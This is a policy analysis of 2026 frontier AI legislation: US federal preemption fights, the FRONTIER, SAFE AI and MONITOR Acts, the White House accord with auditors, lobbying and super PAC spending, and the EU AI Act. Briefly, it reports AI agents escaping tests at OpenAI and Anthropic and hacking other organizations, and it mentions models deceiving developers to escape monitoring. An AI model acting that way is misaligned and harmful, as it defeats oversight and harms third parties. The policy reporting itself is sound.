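Trump signed an executive order on December 11, within days of that failure. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. This revived by executive action the kind of funding condition the Senate had removed by a vote of 99 to 1. The order also asked the president's advisers to propose legislation, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026, CSIS reports.

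Five House Democrats responded with a bill to stop the order from taking effect. Three of them, Doris Matsui, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, are Californians, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Rep. Beyer's office. The three were thus defending states' freedom to regulate their own state's main industry.

The order did not stop the frontier safety laws in California, New York or Illinois. White House pressure had more success in Utah, but Republican states were less likely to pass such laws anyway.

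### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption of state laws with duties for developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks similar to those in SB 53. Developers that broke its safety rules could have owed up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Its audits by federally licensed organizations would have gone beyond what California or New York required.

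In return, the states would have lost the power to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data. But it described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards instead. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

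*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas the state laws mostly do. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore have been more likely to qualify under the federal draft. But the definition left out a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, one of the few events that SB 53 covers without requiring harm.

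Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption of state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also objected to the preemption, arguing that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The House Democrats' commission on AI, co-chaired by Lieu, declined to support the draft, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House AI Commission (2026)).

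### Bills that leave stronger state laws alone

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the other sponsors as Scott Peters of California, Erin Houchin of Indiana, Scott Franklin of Florida and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Peters, a San Diego Democrat, was one of the eight House members who signed a 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The Science Committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of Silicon Valley, also signed the letter.

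*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill's three levels of requirements. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also be subject to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization. By the post's estimate, about five companies would reach this highest level.

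The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold covers some well-funded startups that the state laws miss, but a startup with almost no sales would still not have to be audited.

The July bill still displaced some state law, but only for three specific functions rather than AI development in general. Trahan then rewrote it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her November revision with two proposals from early December, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

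| Proposal (2026) | Sponsors from California | Effect on state laws | Main federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Obernolte (R), Peters (D) | Bars laws on AI development for three years | Required audits, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Obernolte (R), Peters (D) | Displaces laws on three functions | Required audits, emergency authority |
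| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Obernolte has not formally joined | Keeps stronger state laws | Can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Jacobs (D) | Keeps stronger state laws | Evaluators inside companies, limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act, December bill | Schiff (D) | Keeps stronger state laws | Approval required before release |

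The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies, including models meant only for internal use. The Commerce Department's testing center could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources the developer put into them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

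The draft was also the only one of the November and December proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, the state whose own frontier bill the White House had opposed. Maloy introduced it with Jacobs and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. A bill would need far more Republican support to pass the Senate.

Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that many AI companies and their workers are in California, which he represents, and that he had been hearing about existential risk for years (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Like Wiener, he seems to have learned about the dangers partly because he was close to the industry. None of the California House members who sponsored these bills represents the Bay Area. Peters and Jacobs come from San Diego, and Obernolte's district is far inland.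 Californians have written both the bills that would override their state's laws and those that would preserve them, and the split is more between parties than between places with and without developers.

Other members have proposed single measures. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a kill switch for powerful models and want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order shutdowns. Guthrie said in October that he too supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That is a notable change for a Republican chair whose committee could have advanced such a bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models.

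A Senate draft that circulated in September, probably the one Thune was negotiating, would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Even negotiators who accepted strict federal powers wanted to override state laws in return.

Every bill that has not passed expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the December proposals were mostly preparation for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Committee chairs will be more sympathetic to a law without preemption, but the sponsors will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so his opposition could decide the outcome more directly than it has so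 far.

### The SI Force and its auditors

The Trump administration changed its approach to AI risk after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock writes that officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and engaged with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state laws. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

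The reviews soon affected the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, interpreted this as a practice of government approval for frontier models. No statute required such approval. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the result "ad hoc governance" and notes that the Commerce Department's testing center has a budget of only $15 million. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which laws it intended to use to restrict models and whether it would apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States (Sen. Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

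*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord on September 29, two weeks after his "hoax" post. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. All but SpaceX have their headquarters in the Bay Area. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train large models.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Michael came from Uber and Kupor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both Bay Area companies. The industry's home region is therefore better represented on the task force than among the leaders of Congress, though Michael's and Kupor's careers do not show how they will treat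 developers.

On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to convene an independent board committee by the same date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois will require audits a year later, but on firmer terms.

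| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Every developer above the law's thresholds |
| Start | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for finishing an audit | None | Every year |
| Penalty for not complying | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and giving it little to do. The public also might not learn the results, whereas Illinois requires companies to publish a redacted report. Staff at the government's own testing center, in the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the center's independence, according to the Associated Press account in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

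Trump still impedes binding law, but he no longer resists all government control of AI. He has accepted restrictions on a major release and outside auditors, as long as the White House decides when to apply them. Such restrictions can take effect faster than legislation, as the GPT-5.6 case shows. But a president can drop them without a vote, and companies that depend on his goodwill have reason to avoid criticizing him.

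The accord could help or hurt a future law. Tillis has argued that the industry should first work out its own rules and that Congress could then codify some of them, so Republicans may treat the accord as a reason to wait. But companies that have already hired auditors have less reason to fight a law requiring them. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If Congress passed it, Trump could no longer object to the government approving models before release, only to sharing that power with Congress and the courts.

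### One national rule or freedom for the states

Supporters of a national rule mainly argue that developers shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different governments. Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). So far the patchwork is small, because the three state frontier laws share a template. The argument is stronger against the broader state laws on high-risk AI, which impose different duties on thousands of businesses.

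A better argument for national rules is that one state's limits on AI can affect people who had no vote on them. If California capped the pace of self-improving AI, a developer could hardly obey the cap for Californians alone, because it trains one model for everyone, so people in Ohio would live with the cap too. The federal government can also test models against classified information about weapons, which a state agency normally can't see. Trahan's office made the related argument that audit and transparency standards belong at the federal level.

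The case for state freedom rests largely on Congress's record. ARI (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to set a strong federal minimum while letting states go further, as Congress did for strip mining in 1977. The 1965 cigarette labeling law shows the danger of the opposite choice. It required a mild warning and barred the states from requiring a stronger one. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act was meant to avoid that outcome, but three years is a long time in AI. Within six months of the draft's release, Illinois had enacted mandatory audits and Newsom's panel had recommended a state shutdown power. The draft would probably have blocked both until 2029 or later.

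Under a federal minimum, states could still add duties that affect the whole country. Congress could compromise by displacing state rules only where a federal rule on the same subject is at least as strict. Developers would then have one set of rules on most subjects, and states could act where Congress had not. SB 53 already does something similar for incident reports by accepting compliance with an equally strict federal rule.

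One supporter of the July FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures for 18 months. If a law with that delay preempted state rules immediately, developers could go that long without the reporting duties that California now imposes.

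## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Frontier developers employ few voters, but they can hire lobbyists in any capital and spend money on elections in any district. Their filings show how much they spent and which candidates the money supported, but not whether it changed any legislator's vote. Polls are also limited evidence because most people who tell a pollster they want AI regulated have never heard of the bills in question.

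### What lobbying reports show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the figures rose to $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

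These are small sums for a technology company. Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But Meta also lobbies on privacy, taxes and content moderation, and it had spent almost the same, $5.8 million, in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Over the same year, combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia rose 61 percent to about $7.5 million a quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

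Money does not limit how much these companies can lobby. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent about two cents of every $100 on federal lobbying.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", because Anthropic outspends OpenAI and has supported several safety bills. Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on but not which side it took. California likewise requires companies that employ lobbyists to list the bills they worked on, but not to state a position or divide their spending among those bills. A company can also leave the lobbying to a trade group such as Chamber of Progress. The lists of supporters and opponents in legislative analyses are more useful than any spending total for finding out who opposed SB 53.

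### Who pays for the campaigns

Most AI campaign money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two rival networks spent most of that money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

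| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by late October |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

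The spending figures come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of Citation Needed's tracker. Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Ron Conway, the investor who held a fundraiser for Governor Hochul while she was deciding on the RAISE Act, gave Leading the Future $500,000. The main donors on both sides are therefore Bay Area companies and investors, who can spend money in districts where they have no employees.

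The filings omit much of the money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future said by April it had raised more than $140 million, but its super PACs had disclosed only about $81 million by the autumn. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors and may account for much of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this violates disclosure rules.

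Public First's finances are also hard to trace. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, early in 2026 and another $20 million in July. It made the first gift on the condition that the group not use it to influence elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the spring. If the nonprofit kept to the condition, that money came from donors the public can't identify. Anthropic's gift may still have helped by paying for other work and freeing up unrestricted money for elections. Anthropic's staff gave the network's super PACs at least $3 million more with no such condition, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

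Meta has concentrated on the states, which have passed the only binding frontier safety laws. It committed $65 million to state elections through four super PACs and began in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The Illinois money went to at least four races for the state legislature. Two or three months later, the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against. The winners of those races won't take office until January 2027, so the vote doesn't prove the spending failed. Meta may also have spent little of what it promised. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June 22.

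### Why wins and losses prove little

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was about $5 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. Stan reports that Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

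Public First could claim a better record. By the summer it had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. But a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already ahead. Donors may do this on purpose, because a member who expects to win anyway may still remember who helped.

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and supported candidates of both parties. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The threat of spending may have helped the industry in Congress more than any particular race did. Other possible explanations include a president who favored cryptocurrency.

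Public First's network spent about $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, who in December became the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. A donor would hope for this result, but Public First may have chosen her because she already worried about AI. Studies of finance donations and the 2008 bank rescue have the same problem.

### Bores and Wiener

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on primaries nationwide. Counting other groups that helped him, super PACs that favored AI rules spent more than $18 million on the race, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

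Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. The attacks may have worked anyway, or they may have backfired but not by enough to save him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the response in Bores's favor had undermined an attempt to intimidate other legislators. Bot Mutiny reported that Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI. His supporters had an interest in making such claims, but the industry also gained little from the result, because the seat went to another supporter of safety rules.

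Regardless of who won the race, legislators elsewhere could still learn from it that sponsoring a frontier bill can attract $8 million in hostile advertising. The next sponsor may not have allies willing to spend more than twice that.

Scott Wiener faced nothing comparable when he ran for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. In November he defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Public First helped Wiener, according to The Information, but he was not among the eight candidates it had spent the most on by late October, so it had spent less than about $740,000 on him by then. Anthropic employees gave $202,199 to his campaign, by Transformer's count, and $263,000 to Bores's. Altman, whose company had opposed SB 1047, gave Wiener $3,000, according to the local news site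 48 Hills (2026).

San Francisco elected Wiener, who wrote the strictest frontier safety bill to reach a governor, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there. This fits the idea that an industry with few local voters can't protect itself in elections, but the evidence is weak because Wiener had represented the city in the state Senate for years and his contest with Chan was largely about taxes, housing and the war in Gaza.

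### Broad support, low priority

Most Americans want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question offered a clear choice but combined safety with data security, which many people value for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. In an NBC poll that Fortune (2026) cited in June, 57 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

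Poll answers about AI regulation change when the question mentions costs. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned a poll that described the bill to Californians as creating a new state agency and exposing small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Respondents also read that companies might leave the state, taking jobs with them. Only 28 percent supported the bill. Groups that favored it asked about safety testing instead and found large majorities in support. The Chamber's wording was slanted, but it is close to what a governor hears from companies. Neither the Chamber nor Gallup asked Californians and other Americans the same question, so their results can't show whether people near the industry are more reluctant to regulate it.

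Few people base their vote on AI. In October 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, compared with 22 percent who named the economy, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3 percent chose AI as the country's most important problem, more than chose education.

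The campaigns treated AI as more important than these figures suggest. In almost half of the main battleground House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its published advice to allied groups on what to advertise. AI and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. According to Hashim and colleagues, Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that campaigns win by combining small groups that each care intensely about one issue. Gun control and abortion have worked that way, though activists spent decades building those groups of voters.

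Much of the anger is about data centers. On the night Graham lost, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Voters who fear higher electricity bills do not necessarily want audits of frontier models, and a legislator could satisfy them by blocking a building permit. Still, data centers have made the industry unpopular in places where it has hardly any employees, so members of Congress from those places now have less reason to defend it.

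Frontier safety laws have broad public support but are a low priority for voters, as one would expect of laws whose benefits are spread across the whole public. Voters will probably not punish a governor for vetoing a frontier bill, and few will object if the governor signs one. Governors are therefore fairly free to follow companies, donors or their own judgment until an incident makes the issue more urgent.

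### Where the companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reported. Anthropic had asked for amendments and got several. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill, many of them against their own employers' position.

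After Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI said it wanted to work with California on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. Its list did not include the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. Pelosi wrote that "AI springs from California" and praised Newsom for favoring small entrepreneurs and universities over "big tech", though Google also thanked him.

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom that August to treat developers that had joined federal or European safety agreements as complying with state rules. By May 2026 both companies supported Illinois's SB 315, including its annual audits. But OpenAI's president, Brockman, was still a main donor to Leading the Future, whose super PAC spent $8 million against Bores in the same months. Although Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, legislators had reason to wonder whether his donations or the company's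 support for SB 315 reflected its real position.

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described how these warnings met resistance from politicians in Washington. Amodei followed with a more detailed plan in November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law require

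- risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, with evaluators working inside the companies
- a government power to block training runs that are too risky
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one

Amodei does not want a general pause. But the waiting period and the power to block training go further than any of the three state laws.

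### Sincere worry or regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Some members of Congress had voiced similar suspicions in September, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat who researches technology policy, said in the article, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

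Several facts support this reading. Companies have mostly endorsed rules that resemble what they already do. OpenAI opposed the bill that could have kept its models off the market, then supported one that requires an auditor to check its paperwork. Audits may also burden OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI. Philip Morris's competitors made a similar argument about tobacco regulation. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, when a reputation for caution could attract investors and business customers.

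Other facts are hard to explain this way. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though they should have supported it if it mainly protected large companies. Anthropic, then far smaller, accepted it. The state laws passed since then also exempt startups from their main requirements. Amodei's proposed waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model, and in 2026 Anthropic's models were the strongest or close to it. The large gifts from Anthropic's staff suggest they mean what they say about the risks, although many own shares in the company and would gain if regulation helped it.

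The critics also have financial interests. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and a light federal rule that overrides state laws would probably raise the value of those investments.

People who share Amodei's fears raise a different objection. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that OpenAI or Anthropic should stop development even if others continue, because that is the right response to doing something very dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad that Amodei had proposed a slower pace but said "now we have to actually *do it*". Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning a share sale that would speed up the technology.

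Amodei's defenders can answer that a company that paused alone would only hand the lead to its rivals. Coal states faced the same problem in the 1970s, when none wanted to be the only one with strict mining rules. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone. But a company that wanted only good publicity would also call for the rule and refuse to follow it alone, so the refusal doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

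Better evidence would come from how a developer lobbies on rules that impose costs on it without giving it any advantage over competitors. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties, and Newsom's panel suggested that officials, not companies, might choose the auditors. Critics would find it hard to accuse a company of capture if it lobbied for either measure, but would have a much stronger case if it praised regulation in general while lobbying to remove such measures.

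## The European Union and Britain compared

The American states that passed frontier safety laws all worked from California's text, but the European Union agreed on its own rules in December 2023, two months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. The EU has few frontier developers. The best known is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, whose models trail the leading American ones. If legislatures regulate more easily when the companies are elsewhere, the EU should have found it easy to regulate frontier AI. It did pass a stricter law than California's, but three of its governments first tried to replace the binding rules for AI models with a code of conduct.

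### How the EU passes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, must then agree on the same text. When they disagree, negotiators from all three institutions meet in private sessions called trilogues. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly without national legislation.

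No president or governor can veto an EU bill the way Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. A national government that opposes a bill needs allies in the Council, which normally passes a law if at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population vote for it. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they could block a bill with any fourth country but not on their own.

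The Commission also has less reason than a governor to fear a developer's threat to leave. The EU's budget comes mostly from payments by member countries, and the EU collects no tax on a developer's profits or its employees' pay. National governments do collect those taxes, so Lindblom's theory predicts that they would resist more than Parliament or the Commission, as they did in 2023.

### The dispute over foundation models

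The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that ChatGPT's success persuaded policymakers to cover the underlying models too. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the companies that build these models.

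The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe to lobby, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that two startups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, made the decisive difference. Mistral had opened a Brussels office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says O had influence with President Macron and played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models.

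On November 18, 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to publish data sheets on their models instead of facing binding rules. The sheets would include intended uses and the results of bias studies, and developers would face penalties only after repeatedly breaking a code of conduct. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the code would bind only companies that signed it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the three governments had reversed course under pressure from their own AI companies and could cause the entire AI Act to fail.

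Lobbying probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Italy joined the paper without having a developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The three governments also had a respectable argument, similar to Newsom's complaint ten months later that SB 1047 ignored where people used a system. Politicians from the three countries didn't all agree, either. Brando Benifei, an Italian and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, wanted the rules in the law itself, though his party was in opposition in Rome.

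Mistral was seven months old and had at most a few dozen employees, so France was defending an industry it hoped to have, as Hochul was in New York.

### What survived

The three governments lost on the main point. The Commission offered a compromise that weakened the rules but kept stricter ones for more powerful models. Negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks. Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, 2024).

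Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the EU threshold in less than 12 days, compared with 116 for California's. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group and must revise the threshold when technology makes it outdated, whereas in California only the legislature can make such changes.

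The day before Parliament's vote, Corporate Europe Observatory and two other watchdogs complained that lobbying had largely exempted general-purpose AI from the rules. The complaint was fair for ordinary models, whose makers mostly have to produce documents, but it understated the stricter rules that apply to other models.

Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for the European Commission. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act, but a company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code to replace those duties.

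The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta declined to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the act (Kroet, 2025). Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That gave companies a reason to sign even if they disliked the law.

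### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary), and require a company to fix a problem or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion. The fine for withholding information or access can reach 1 percent of revenue or €7.5 million.

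The Commission imposes these fines itself, which matters because American technology companies also cluster within Europe. Under the EU's privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the case. For Google, Meta and many others that country is Ireland, and critics have long accused the Irish regulator of being slow. The AI Act's rules for AI models give host countries no such role.

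Christoph thinks the AI Office is badly understaffed and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. Before the office had legal powers, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the office would get access once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In June Anthropic agreed to provide access, The Next Web reported. The approaching deadline may have helped, although OpenAI had offered access to a new model without one.

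The first big case may concern the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

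The case has a legal weakness, because the act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned in October whether the act covers such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack avoids this obstacle because it rests on general laws and concerns a local company. A government with a large market can set conditions for products sold there, but it has a weaker claim over what happens in a laboratory on another continent. If more of the danger comes from models that companies test or use internally, the size of the EU's market will help it less, and the rules of each company's home state will matter more.

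### The duties that Europe postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The start date of the rules for general-purpose models did not change.

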